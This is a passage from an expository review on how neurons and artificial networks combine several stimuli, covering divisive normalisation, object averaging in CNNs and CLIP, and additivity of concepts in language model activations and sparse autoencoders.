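Fruit flies detect odours with receptor neurons that pass their signals to the antennal lobe, where each neuron receives its main input from one type of receptor. An odour that doesn't drive a given neuron can still suppress its response to an odour that does. The normalisation equation fits these responses accurately, with the suppressing odour appearing only in the denominator. For example, with an exponent of 1 and a constant of 1, a neuron needs an input of 1 to reach half of its maximum response. If the suppressing odour adds 3 to the denominator, the neuron needs an input of 4 to reach the same level.

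Neurons that combine two senses show both sublinear and superadditive responses. The review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) describes a 1986 study in which Meredith and Stein recorded from the superior colliculus of cats, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the gaze. They compared neurons' responses to sight and sound together with the sum of their responses to each alone. Very few neurons matched the sum, with some responding more and others less. Other areas, such as one in the mouse frontal cortex, do add auditory and visual evidence.

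Ghosh and Butler also describe a normalisation model by Ohshiro and colleagues that reproduces many of these effects. A simplified version shows how one neuron can be superadditive at some times and sublinear at others. In this version, sight and sound drive the neuron equally, the exponent is 2, the constant is 1, and the pool term equals the neuron's own squared drive.

| Drive from each sense | Response to one sense | Response to both | Response to both as a share of the sum |
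|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The neuron adds the two inputs before squaring them. When the inputs are weak, the denominator is almost constant, so doubling the drive nearly quadruples the response. When they are strong, the response to one sense is already near its maximum, so the second sense can add little. Weak stimuli therefore gain most from being combined, a pattern researchers call inverse effectiveness.

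### How a circuit might divide

The equation relates responses to inputs, and several kinds of circuit could produce this relationship. Heeger's lecture slides at NYU give a partial list of six candidate mechanisms.

In the most direct mechanism, the pool excites inhibitory neurons, which open channels in the membrane of the neuron they suppress. By Ohm's law, the voltage change from an input current equals the current divided by the membrane's conductance, so doubling the conductance halves the effect of every input. Inhibition clearly matters in the fly's antennal lobe, where a drug that blocks it greatly reduces the suppression between odours. In V1, however, blocking one of the main types of inhibitory receptor left cross-orientation suppression unchanged.

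Suppression could also arise without inhibition within the cortex if the signals that reach V1 already combine sublinearly. For example, if an input cell's response to a stimulus of strength $x$ is $x/(1+x)$, two stimuli of strength 4 give 0.80 each and 0.89 together, just over half the sum. A spike threshold then makes any drop in the input proportionally larger in the output. If the threshold is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the input, from 1.0 to 0.9, reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.4, or by 20 per cent. Synapses that weaken with use could have a similar effect. These mechanisms work only when both stimuli act through the same incoming fibres, so they could explain suppression between overlapping gratings but not suppression by a stimulus well outside the neuron's receptive field, the region where stimuli can drive it.

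The timing also suggests at least two mechanisms. Suppression between overlapping gratings begins almost immediately, as expected if it came from the inputs. Suppression from the surroundings is slower and depends more on orientation, which points to feedback within the cortex.

Ahmadian, Rubin and Miller (2013), in *Analysis of the stabilized supralinear network*, offer an explanation that relies on such feedback. In their model, excitatory and inhibitory neurons are connected to one another, and each neuron's firing rate is a power of its total input:

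$$r = k\,[\text{input}]_+^{\,n}, \qquad n > 1 .$$

When stimuli are weak, the neurons barely affect one another. Each one raises its external input to a power, so responses to two stimuli are superadditive. The slope of this function increases with the neuron's firing rate, so the same connection has a larger effect at higher rates. With an exponent of 2, a fourfold increase in a neuron's rate doubles the effect of its incoming connections. Eventually the excitatory neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity would grow uncontrollably without inhibition. If the inhibition is strong enough, it stabilises the network by cancelling most of the external input. The remaining input grows more slowly than the stimulus, and responses to two stimuli become sublinear for a broad range of connection strengths.

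No neuron in this model performs a division or needs to saturate. Ahmadian and colleagues cite recordings in which V1 neurons followed a power law over their whole range of visual responses, with exponents between 2 and 5. They also cite the more surprising finding that a V1 cell receives less inhibition when a surrounding stimulus suppresses it. This is hard to explain if suppression is just extra inhibition from the pool, but it can happen in a network where the excitatory neurons depend on inhibition for stability. The surround reduces excitation throughout the network, and the inhibitory neurons then fire less as well.

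### Deriving competition from efficient coding

A different approach starts with a task for the neurons and asks what responses would perform it well. In sparse coding, the network has to rebuild its input $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, using little activity. Lian and Burkitt write the change in the vector of responses $s$ as proportional to

$$A^\top(x - As) - H(s) ,$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $H$ is a self-regulating mechanism that restrains each neuron's response. The term $As$ is the network's reconstruction, so each neuron responds to what the reconstruction has missed. In predictive coding, a higher layer sends down a prediction and receives only the error. With two layers, a linear prediction and directions of fixed length, the equations are the same.

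This scheme can remove the interference between overlapping features. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, and both features are present at strength 1. Reading either feature directly gives 1.5. With no restraint from $H$, the responses settle at the correct value of 1 each, because each neuron subtracts the 0.5 that comes from the other feature.

The mechanism $H$ can add saturation. For a single neuron with driving input $D$, the response $s$ settles where $D - s = H(s)$. If $H(s) = \sigma s/(1-s) - s$, the solution is $s = D/(\sigma + D)$, which is the normalisation equation for a neuron whose pool contains only itself. Lian and Burkitt trained such a model on patches of natural images and obtained neurons that resembled V1 cells and whose responses saturated as contrast increased.

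Sparse coding and normalisation differ on how neurons compete with one another, which is distinct from saturation within one neuron. In sparse coding, neurons suppress one another in proportion to the overlap between their directions, so features at right angles don't compete. In normalisation, an unselective pool suppresses all neurons equally. The pool that Burg and colleagues learned gives the most weight to similar orientations, so it has something in common with both.

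*Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* (2017) derives division from the problem of estimating what is present using noisy signals. A network in which local inhibitory neurons divide the responses of excitatory ones can compute the best possible estimates. Its responses follow Heeger's standard equation for a class of simple stimuli but not in general, so that equation may be a special case.

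### Benefits, and disputes about the pool

A likely benefit of normalisation is that the pattern of responses changes little when lighting or contrast changes. In the first example, with a constant of 1, halving the contrast of A halves both its drive and its contribution to the pool, but the response falls only from 0.91 to 0.83. This stability helps a later neuron with fixed weights recognise the same stimulus at different contrasts. Normalisation also keeps responses within the limited range of firing rates that neurons can produce, but it makes the absolute strength of a stimulus harder to determine from the responses.

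Another proposed benefit of normalisation is less redundancy. Neighbouring parts of an image often belong to the same object and have similar features, so the neurons that represent them carry overlapping information. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* (2019) connects this idea with evidence that similar features suppress each other more than dissimilar ones. If normalisation does reduce redundancy, the normalisation pool should reflect which features tend to occur together in the world.

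Researchers still disagree about the composition of the pool and whether it is fixed. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* (2026) describes recent models in which the pool changes with the task and the context. This flexibility may be realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the equation can fit addition, averaging or a response dominated by either stimulus if the weights can be chosen freely. Bao and Tsao's result is persuasive largely because they estimated the weights from a separate signal instead of choosing them to fit the responses to pairs of stimuli.

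## What vision networks do with two or more objects

Neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex tend to average their responses to two unrelated objects. When the response to a pair is plotted against the sum of the responses to each object alone, the slope is about 0.55. Since 2016, researchers have tested whether networks trained to classify photographs do the same. Most of these networks learned from images with a single target object, so their training did not directly favour any way of combining two.

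### Slopes in AlexNet and VGG-16

Tripp made 16 pairs by placing one of four pictures above the centre of a grey background and one of four others below it. He recorded responses in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, both convolutional networks. In the second-last layer of AlexNet, responses to pairs were much more scattered than in the monkey data, and typically fell between the average and the sum of the responses to the two pictures alone. In every layer he examined, the mean angle and the most common angle were both between 27 degrees (averaging) and 45 degrees (addition).

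This held even in the output layers, where a softmax makes the classes compete. The outputs of a softmax always add up to 1, so the layer's total response to a pair is exactly half the combined totals for its two members. But a single class's response to the pair need not be the average of its responses to the two objects. Suppose a banana alone gives "banana" 0.9, a shoe alone gives "shoe" 0.9, each gives the other class almost nothing, and the pair gives "banana" 0.8 and "shoe" 0.1. The response to the pair is then close to the sum for "banana" and far below the average for "shoe". A sample biased towards strong responses to pairs would include "banana" and might leave out "shoe", so the layer would look more additive than it is. Tripp's check with randomly chosen units covered AlexNet's second-last layer, which has no softmax.

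Jacob and colleagues followed VGG-16 through its later layers and found that the slopes fell almost steadily. In layer 37, near the output, they were 0.60 for two objects and 0.42 for three, where averaging would give 0.50 and 0.33. Divisive normalisation fits these two numbers well. If the exponent is 1, each object adds 1 to the pool and the constant is $\sigma$, the response to $k$ objects is

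$$\frac{\sigma+1}{\sigma+k}$$

of the sum of the single responses. A slope of 0.60 for pairs requires a constant of 0.5, which predicts 0.43 for triples. Yet VGG-16 has no step that divides by pooled activity before its final softmax. It consists of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers.

An untrained copy of VGG-16, with random weights, had a slope of 0.5, as expected from perfect averaging, but only because it responded to every image in almost the same way. In layer 37, its responses to pairs of natural images had an average correlation of 0.98. Jacob and colleagues call the result trivial and conclude that only the trained network shows both averaging and selectivity. Because the slope is already 0.5 before training, comparing slopes before and after can't show how much averaging the training produced.

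### The comparison with human brain scans

Mocz and colleagues asked whether a good slope for a whole layer reflects averaging in its individual units. They reanalysed brain scans of ten people who had looked at shoes, bicycles, guitars and couches. Each block of trials showed either ten examples of one category, all above or all below the centre of the screen, or two categories at once, one above and one below. This gave 8 single-object conditions and 12 pair conditions. To keep their attention on the objects, participants pressed a key whenever the same object appeared twice in a row.

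The researchers then gave the same images to five networks: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, CORnet-S and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car unit). They compared three late layers of each with the lateral occipital cortex, the human counterpart of the monkey's inferotemporal cortex.

| Measure | Human lateral occipital cortex | Fifteen network layers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall slope | 0.573 | No different from the human slope in 8 layers |
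| Voxels or units with slopes of 0.45 to 0.55 | About 75% | 5–35%, depending on the layer |
| Correlation with the average of the single patterns | No different from 1 after noise correction | Above 0.8 in all layers, but only 1 layer matched the brain |

The human slope of 0.573 comes from the 75 most reliable voxels in each person. With all voxels included, it was 0.561. Neither value differed significantly from the monkey neurons' 0.55. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.63 for the 0.573 slope, so a network layer could differ quite a lot from the human average without the test detecting it.

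All three GoogLeNet layers passed the slope test, but layers with similar slopes could have very different distributions of units around the fitted line. In the last layer of ResNet-50, which had a slope of 0.576, the distribution was roughly normal, much like that of the voxels. One GoogLeNet layer had a slope of 0.529 but lacked such a distribution. An AlexNet layer had the distribution but a slope of 0.656.

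The networks differed from the brain more clearly in their pattern correlations. Only the last layer of ResNet-50 matched the brain on both slope and pattern. In the other 14 layers, the average of the two single-object patterns predicted the pair's pattern less well than it did in the brain. Weighting the two objects equally gave the best fit in both the networks and the brain. When the researchers kept only the units with slopes near 0.5, the correlation rose in 10 of those 14 layers, but only three then matched the brain.

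Mocz and colleagues conclude that the networks distort an object's representation when another object is present, which could make familiar objects harder to recognise in new surroundings. They acknowledge that correlations above 0.8 could also be seen as a resemblance to the brain, but reply that a high correlation is unsurprising because the pair contains the same visual features as the two single images.

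The contrast between 75 per cent of voxels and 5 to 35 per cent of units is less informative than it looks, because a voxel contains millions of neurons and pooling brings slopes closer together. If the slopes of individual units vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, only 16 per cent of them will be between 0.45 and 0.55. If the units are also independent and respond about equally strongly, averaging them in groups of 25 reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, and 68 per cent of the groups will be in that range. Neighbouring neurons are not independent, so pooling probably has a weaker effect per neuron in the brain, but each voxel pools far more of them. A fairer comparison would average the network's units in groups before calculating slopes.

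The pattern comparison also favours the brain somewhat, because the brain's score can be raised by the noise correction, which the networks' correlations did not need.

### Recurrence, shape and different training

Normalisation in the brain may depend on lateral or feedback connections, which AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 lack. CORnet-S, modelled on the primate visual system, has recurrent connections, which pass activity through the same units more than once. But Mocz and colleagues found that it averaged no better than the other networks by either measure.

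They also tested whether relying on shape would help, using three versions of ResNet-50 trained partly or wholly on stylised images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to rely on texture, and stylised images encourage them to use shape. The best version matched the human slope in its last two layers, whereas the original matched it only in the last. None of the three did better than the original on the pattern measure.

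Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested a much wider range of networks, 32 in all. They compared 14 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, trained on the same images by the same method. To vary the training data, they tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, each in versions trained on objects, scenes or faces. To vary the training method, they tested versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that had been given ordinary supervised training, adversarial training or one of two kinds of self-supervised training, which needs no labels. In the second-last layer of every network, they found what they call object normalisation, for both pairs and triples of objects.

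Their criterion was lenient, because any positive score on a scale from −1 to 1 counted as the property being present. They describe the object normalisation measure as the average slope, with targets of 0.5 and 0.33. If the score is simply that slope, an additive network would also pass, with a slope of 1. The result therefore doesn't establish that all 32 networks average.

The ranking of networks doesn't help much either. Rajesh and colleagues calculated each network's overall similarity to the brain, with 1 as a perfect match, and the networks scored between 0.092 and 0.139. But this score combines object normalisation with a dozen or so unrelated properties, such as confusion between mirror images. Architecture had the largest effect on the whole set of properties, but it may not have the largest effect on averaging.

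The untrained control matters for interpreting the face-trained networks, which might respond to most non-face objects in nearly the same way. Their slopes would then be close to 0.5 for the same trivial reason as in untrained VGG-16. Reporting the correlation between responses to different objects alongside each slope would show whether this is happening.

### Averaging without a normalisation circuit

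These experiments leave two possible explanations for a layer slope near 0.5. Training may build the equivalent of divisive normalisation out of other operations, or the units may combine objects in many different ways, with a mean slope that happens to be near 0.5.

Negative weights and a ReLU are enough to produce the second result. Suppose A adds 1 to each of three units, and B adds a different amount to each.

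| Contribution of B | A alone | B alone | A and B | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One unit adds, one appears to average and one stops responding, so the mean share is 0.5 even though no unit performs division. A classifier could plausibly contain such a mixture, because training penalises a high score for "guitar" on a picture of a shoe. Units that detect guitars should therefore acquire negative weights on features of shoes, but keep positive weights on features that guitars have in common with other objects.

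Division by a common pool instead predicts that the slopes should cluster. If the pool grows by the same amount for all units, each unit keeps about the same fraction of its summed response. The wide scatter found by Tripp and by Mocz and colleagues therefore counts against a common divisor. The close fit to the two VGG-16 slopes supports a common divisor, but this evidence is weaker because the fit used one adjustable constant to match only two numbers, each summarizing a whole layer.

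Zoccolan and colleagues found that real neurons scatter too, after they removed differences in overall firing rate between neurons. A network unit should be compared with a single neuron that has responded to the same pairs, with the same correction. Tripp's study comes closest because he compared his units with single neurons, but the images were different and he did not remove the noise from the neurons' responses. That noise should have made the neurons look more scattered, so his finding that the units vary more than the neurons is probably real.

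On balance, the evidence favours a mixture of rules in individual units, at least in convolutional networks. A more direct test would pair object A with a second object that produces no response in a unit on its own. A common divisor would reduce all such units' responses to A by about the same fraction. With mixed weights, the second object would leave some units unaffected and silence others. It could also raise a unit's response if it made a positive contribution too small to reach the threshold alone.

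### Sums of objects in vision transformers

Unlike in VGG-16, attention and layer normalisation make objects compete in vision transformers. Uselis and colleagues studied how the summary vectors of two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, represent computer-generated scenes with two objects.

On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's vectors, the vector for each two-object scene was close to the line between the vectors for each object alone. This could result from averaging the two vectors, or from adding them and scaling the sum to a standard length. Which of these happens doesn't affect how CLIP matches images with captions, because CLIP compares vectors only by the angle between them.

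Uselis and colleagues then modelled the vector for each scene as a sum of two object vectors, estimating each object's vector by averaging over all scenes that contained it. The fit tests whether each object makes a separate contribution that stays the same whatever its partner is. A good fit doesn't mean that the response to a pair equals the sum of the responses to each object alone. Suppose the single-object vectors, measured from the overall mean, are $a$ and $b$, and the network averages them exactly, giving $(a+b)/2$ for the pair. If each object's partners average out to zero, the estimated vectors are $a/2$ and $b/2$. Their sum is $(a+b)/2$, so the additive model fits perfectly even though the response to the pair is only half of $a+b$.

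The table gives the results for photorealistic scenes with two animals. The researchers tested retrieval by checking whether the reconstructed vector was closer to the correct scene than to any other in the collection.

| Model | Variance explained, ignoring position | Variance explained, with position | Correct scene retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% | 53% | 25% |
| CLIP | 75% | 84% | 93% |
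| DINOv2 | 78% | 86% | 86% |

In the untrained network, separate contributions from the two objects explain about half of the variance, so some of this structure comes from the architecture and the images. Training adds a good deal more. In simpler scenes of coloured shapes, the model still explained 72 per cent of the variance with three objects, and 70 per cent when the objects partly hid one another. Overlap reduced retrieval accuracy more, from 76 to 65 per cent. The structure also extended to a more realistic set of 625 images, which the researchers generated with an image model. In this set, 54 per cent of the reconstructions retrieved the right image, compared with 0.16 per cent by chance.

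The objects' contributions are separate enough to edit. One test subtracted one object's vector from the vector for a scene of coloured shapes, added another object's, and checked whether the result was closest to the vector for the intended new scene. In CLIP, it was in 100 per cent of cases, to the nearest per cent, when the original objects differed in both colour and shape, but in only 38 per cent when they shared a colour or a shape. In DINOv2, the success rate fell from 89 to 30 per cent. Uselis and colleagues suggest that interference is responsible. When both objects are red, for example, their vectors overlap, so subtracting one also removes part of the other. In such scenes, a partial replacement often worked better than a full one.

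Edits in CLIP worked almost as well with object vectors taken from images of each object alone. These edits succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the two objects had no features in common, so an object's contribution to a pair points in much the same direction as its vector from a single-object image. When the objects shared a feature, the edits succeeded only 8 per cent of the time.

### Large and central objects count for more

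Mocz and colleagues used pairs of objects of about the same size in their studies, which may be why equal weights fitted best. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones. For each of seven CLIP-type models, they checked which single-object image had the vector closest to the whole scene's vector.

| Images | Closest to the large object | Expected with no preference |
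|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | 60–87% | 25% |
| Photographs | 37–44% | 25% |

The ranges cover the different models. For the photographs, the single-object images came from another collection, so a poorer match between the two sets may partly explain the weaker preference.

These percentages measure how often the scene's vector is closest to the large object's vector, and they can be much higher than the large object's share of the scene's vector. Suppose two objects have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the scene's vector is 55 per cent one and 45 per cent the other. The scene's vector is closer to the first object's every time, although it is a nearly equal mixture. A result of 87 per cent could therefore come from either a moderately unequal average or winner-take-all.

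The proposed cause also suggests a weighted average. Abbasi and colleagues measured the attention from the summary vector's token to each patch in scenes with three objects, and found that larger objects received more in total. If all object patches had equal weight, an object covering 60 patches would supply three quarters of the mixture when shown beside one covering 20. The smaller object would lose influence because of its area, without the larger one directly suppressing it. Abbasi and colleagues report the same bias toward larger objects in other vision transformers.

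CLIP's text encoder is similarly biased toward the object mentioned first. When a caption named four objects, the first was the closest match in 44 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Two sentence encoders trained only on text were slightly biased toward the last object. Abbasi and colleagues think the image encoder's bias spreads to the text encoder during training, because captions tend to mention larger objects first.

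Position may matter as well as size. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to the edge removed "dog" from the concepts with high weights in CLIP's image vector. The paper describes small or off-centre objects as vanishing from the vector, but its method could make a weak concept look absent. The method approximates the image vector by a weighted sum of concept vectors, with a penalty on the total weight. If the concept vectors were perpendicular and of length 1, a concept with a reading of $r$ would get a weight of $r-\lambda$, or zero if $r$ is below $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.15, a dog whose reading dropped from 0.5 to 0.1 would get a weight of zero while still contributing to the vector.

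*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) mapped which image regions contributed to each label in a picture of a person and a motorcycle. The "motorcycle" response was strong but included the person, while the "person" response was weak and barely located the person. The paper attributes this to training on images with captions, which rewards CLIP for representing the most prominent object together with its usual context. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the response to a prominent object can include part of another object as well as outweigh the response to it.

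### Crowded images

As more objects appear in an image, the image's vector moves away from the vector of each object's label. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured this on photographs with different numbers of labelled objects. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels were no closer to the photographs than to images of random noise.

Similarity would decline this way even if CLIP represented every object perfectly. If $k$ objects contribute equally along perpendicular directions, the cosine between the scene's vector and each object's direction is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.35 for eight objects. This is the same factor as under RMSNorm. The comparison with noise shows that the similarity score has become a poor way to detect an object, but a decoder trained on the image vectors might still find it.

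*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained such decoders on scenes of coloured shapes. For images, the accuracy of linear classifiers at identifying a particular object's attributes fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. For text, accuracy stayed above 0.8. The paper suggests that text has an advantage because each object has its own words, whereas the image encoder must determine which pixels belong together.

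The patch vectors separate objects better than the summary vector does. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) examined a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, patches attended to other patches with similar surfaces, such as red paint. From the early to the middle layers, the vectors increasingly encoded which object each patch belonged to. Even the two identical cars had distinct representations. In the highest layers, the patches began to group by type of object, and information about position faded.

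## What language models do when several concepts are active

Concepts are harder to isolate in text than in images. An experimenter can photograph a dog and a car separately and then together, but removing the car from "the dog slept in the car" also changes the sentence's length and grammar. Some concepts never appear alone, since every word in a sentence has a part of speech and every French text is about something. Two concepts may also belong to different tokens. Each token has its own residual stream, so the concepts can combine only where attention has copied information across. Researchers also don't know a model's features in advance, so they have to estimate them using methods that rely on further assumptions.

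Few studies have directly measured whether concepts add in a model's activations. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared measured activations with sums of separately estimated parts. Most of the other evidence comes from dictionaries fitted to activations, or from the text a model writes after researchers add vectors to its activations. Conclusions about addition drawn from that evidence are inferences.

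### How long a concept stays present

The directions a sparse autoencoder learns, called latents, serve as estimates of a model's features. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tracked the reading along a latent's direction after the latent had activated. Suppose the reading is 5 at the token where the latent activates, 2 ten tokens later, and 1 on an average token. After those ten tokens, the latent keeps (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or a quarter, of its initial rise above average.

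In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, latent readings faded more slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from unrelated sentences, and the rate varied widely between latents. Two concepts mentioned several words apart can therefore be present in one activation vector, but probably at unequal strengths. A researcher who wants to compare the mixture with its parts has to measure those strengths, because the prompt doesn't determine them.

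Luo and colleagues then trained an autoencoder that learns how long each latent's activation should persist. At every token, it keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the latent's previous value and adds $1-\lambda$ times the new activation. An earlier activation's contribution halves in about seven tokens when $\lambda = 0.9$, and in about 69 when $\lambda = 0.99$. Most latents decayed quickly. The slowest 1 per cent carried information about the document's subject, so one vector can represent both a topic and the current word even though they change on different timescales.

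### Testing addition with words and grammatical classes

Houghton and colleagues avoided the need for "A alone" by crossing two properties, as in a factorial experiment. They chose 78 words, such as "walk", that occur as both nouns and verbs, and averaged each word's activation vectors over its uses in each class. They then split every average into four parts:

$$M_{ic} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic} .$$

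Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of word $i$, $\beta_c$ is the effect of class $c$, and the interaction $\gamma_{ic}$ is the remainder. If the effects of word and class add, $\gamma$ is zero, and changing a noun to a verb moves every word's vector by the same amount. Suppose that along one direction "walk" has the value 5 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "paint" has 3 and 5. For "walk" as a verb, the first three terms sum to $5.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.5$, so the interaction is $9 - 8.5 = 0.5$.

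They applied this to Pythia and OPT-BabyLM models, in three sizes each, and repeated it with 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. To keep noise from looking like interaction, they estimated each part on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves shared. The table gives each part's share of the squared variation between the averages at the deepest layer.

| Classes compared | Word | Class | Interaction |
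|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject and object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1 per cent at the embedding layer, before the model has combined any context, and it grew with depth. Addition is thus a good first approximation, but mainly because words differ so much from one another. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the class effect in every model, so more than half of the squared change from noun to verb is specific to the word. A classifier that could use neither the word's identity nor the shared class direction still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy.

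Some of the interaction between word and class may come from the language itself. "A walk" can mean a route, but "to walk" cannot, so the model may be representing a difference in meaning rather than combining features nonlinearly. To test whether an interaction would appear without such differences, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class had purely additive effects. Networks with a ReLU still developed a detectable interaction in 45 per cent of runs, against the 5 per cent expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop one. The typical size of the interaction was only 0.6 per cent, far less than in the language models.

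Like the additive fits to two-object scenes in CLIP and DINOv2, the test can't distinguish addition from averaging. It also averages over context, which removes 56 to 72 per cent of the variation between individual tokens. That variation is where the model represents most of the other concepts in a sentence.

### What reconstruction error says about addition

A sparse autoencoder applies to ordinary text without chosen pairs, and addition is built into its decoder:

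$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i ,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstructed activation vector, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $z_i$ is its activation. It is tempting to treat the reconstruction error as a measure of how far the model departs from addition. It isn't one, as a small example shows.

An autoencoder can rebuild a model's activations exactly even when the model doesn't combine concepts additively. Suppose concept A alone gives the vector (1, 0, 0) and concept B alone gives (0, 1, 0). If the model averages them, the pair gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which the autoencoder rebuilds by setting the latents for A and B to 0.5. If the pair instead gives (1, 1, 1), with a third component that neither concept produces alone, an autoencoder that also has a latent for (0, 0, 1) can rebuild it. This works because the autoencoder sums the latents active on each input, and a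 latent's activation can differ between inputs.

A large reconstruction error is just as ambiguous. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The unexplained variance could come partly from interactions between concepts, but also from rare features missing from the dictionary. The training penalty on large activations also adds some error because it makes latents activate too weakly.

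Traces of earlier tokens are another source of reconstruction error. Luo and colleagues added the latents' past activations to the reconstruction of the current token, and this explained part of the remaining error on new text. Activations taken from shuffled documents explained none of it. The autoencoder had left these traces out of its sum, so this part of the error is not evidence that concepts fail to add.

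Good scores on other tests may not help much either. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Testing addition with an autoencoder would require comparing each latent's activation in the pair with its activation when the other concept is absent. This comparison raises the problem of "A alone" again, and it works only if the latents correspond to single concepts.

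### How an autoencoder can merge two concepts

A sparse autoencoder's latents may not correspond to single concepts if two concepts often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) analyses what an ideal autoencoder would learn when it has fewer latents than there are concepts. In the paper's model, each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions are all at right angles. The squared error on an input is then the number of concepts the reconstruction misses or wrongly includes.

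Suppose there are two latents and three concepts: "doctor", "hospital" and "tax". Out of 100 inputs, "doctor" and "hospital" occur together in 20, each occurs without the other in 5, and "tax" occurs by itself in 15.

| What the two latents represent | Errors per 100 inputs |
|---|---|
| Doctor; tax | 25 |
| Hospital; tax | 25 |
| Doctor; hospital | 15 |
| Doctor and hospital merged; tax | 10 |

The merged latent is wrong only on the 10 inputs that contain one of its two concepts without the other. It also saves on the number of active latents, which training keeps low, because one activation accounts for two concepts. Writing $p$ with subscripts for the probability that exactly those concepts are present, merging $i$ with $j$ beats dropping $i$ when

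$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk} .$$

The condition requires $i$ to be present in more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. Correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two independent concepts that are each present in 60 per cent of inputs satisfy the condition, but a concept whose frequency rises from 1 to 40 per cent when $j$ is present doesn't, even though it is strongly correlated with $j$.

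An autoencoder latent that merges two concepts can make an additive network look non-additive. If the latent activates fully whenever either concept is present, it activates just as strongly for either concept alone as for the pair, so the concepts seem to compete. If it activates only when both are present, their combination seems superadditive. In either case, the network's activation vector could be an exact sum, and the apparent interaction could come entirely from the autoencoder.

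It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because real concepts vary in strength, their directions overlap, and real autoencoders have biases that the analysis leaves out. But the shortage of latents is realistic, since even 34 million didn't cover everything Claude 3 Sonnet represents.

Labels may not reveal that a latent merges several concepts. Mencattini and colleagues used a theorem to predict that an autoencoder with fewer active latents and a smaller error should have more mixed latents, then checked whether common interpretability scores matched this prediction. On one group of autoencoders for Gemma, a score based on automatic descriptions gave the opposite order in 89 per cent of comparisons. This is suggestive, but the theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder under each limit, and two imperfectly trained ones don't have to follow it.

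### Adding products to the decoder

A decoder that includes products of latents can represent interactions explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder and extended the decoder to

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk} .$$

The vector $b_{ij}$ contributes only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The motivating example is "Starbucks", which involves stars and coffee but has a meaning that neither suggests. An ordinary autoencoder can represent it with a separate latent, which obscures its connection to stars and coffee, or with the latents for stars and coffee, which don't distinguish the company from a text about coffee and stars.

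With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own learned vector. PolySAE projects the latents onto a small set of shared directions, typically 64, and squares or cubes the results. Squaring a weighted sum multiplies every pair of its terms, so a few shared directions can cover all the pairs. For GPT-2, this adds about 3 per cent to the number of parameters. Because all the pairs share these directions, their effects can't be unrelated.

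Koromilas and colleagues compared ordinary and polynomial decoders in three kinds of autoencoder on each of four language models with up to two billion parameters. They tested how well the single best latent could classify texts, for example by language or topic. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher with polynomial decoders in all 12 comparisons, by a mean of about 8 points. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, the gains were only 0.7 to 4.7 points.

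The polynomial decoder did not improve reconstruction. Judging by the rounded errors, it did worse in seven comparisons, equally well in two and better in three. PolySAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder when $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, so the extra terms should have reduced the error if activations contained much structure that only products could express. Perhaps the ordinary autoencoder already had separate latents for the important combinations. The results favour PolySAE as a way of keeping latents simple, but they don't show that the network multiplies its features. Similarly, weighted sums accounted for nearly all of the effect of Claflin's earlier correction model.

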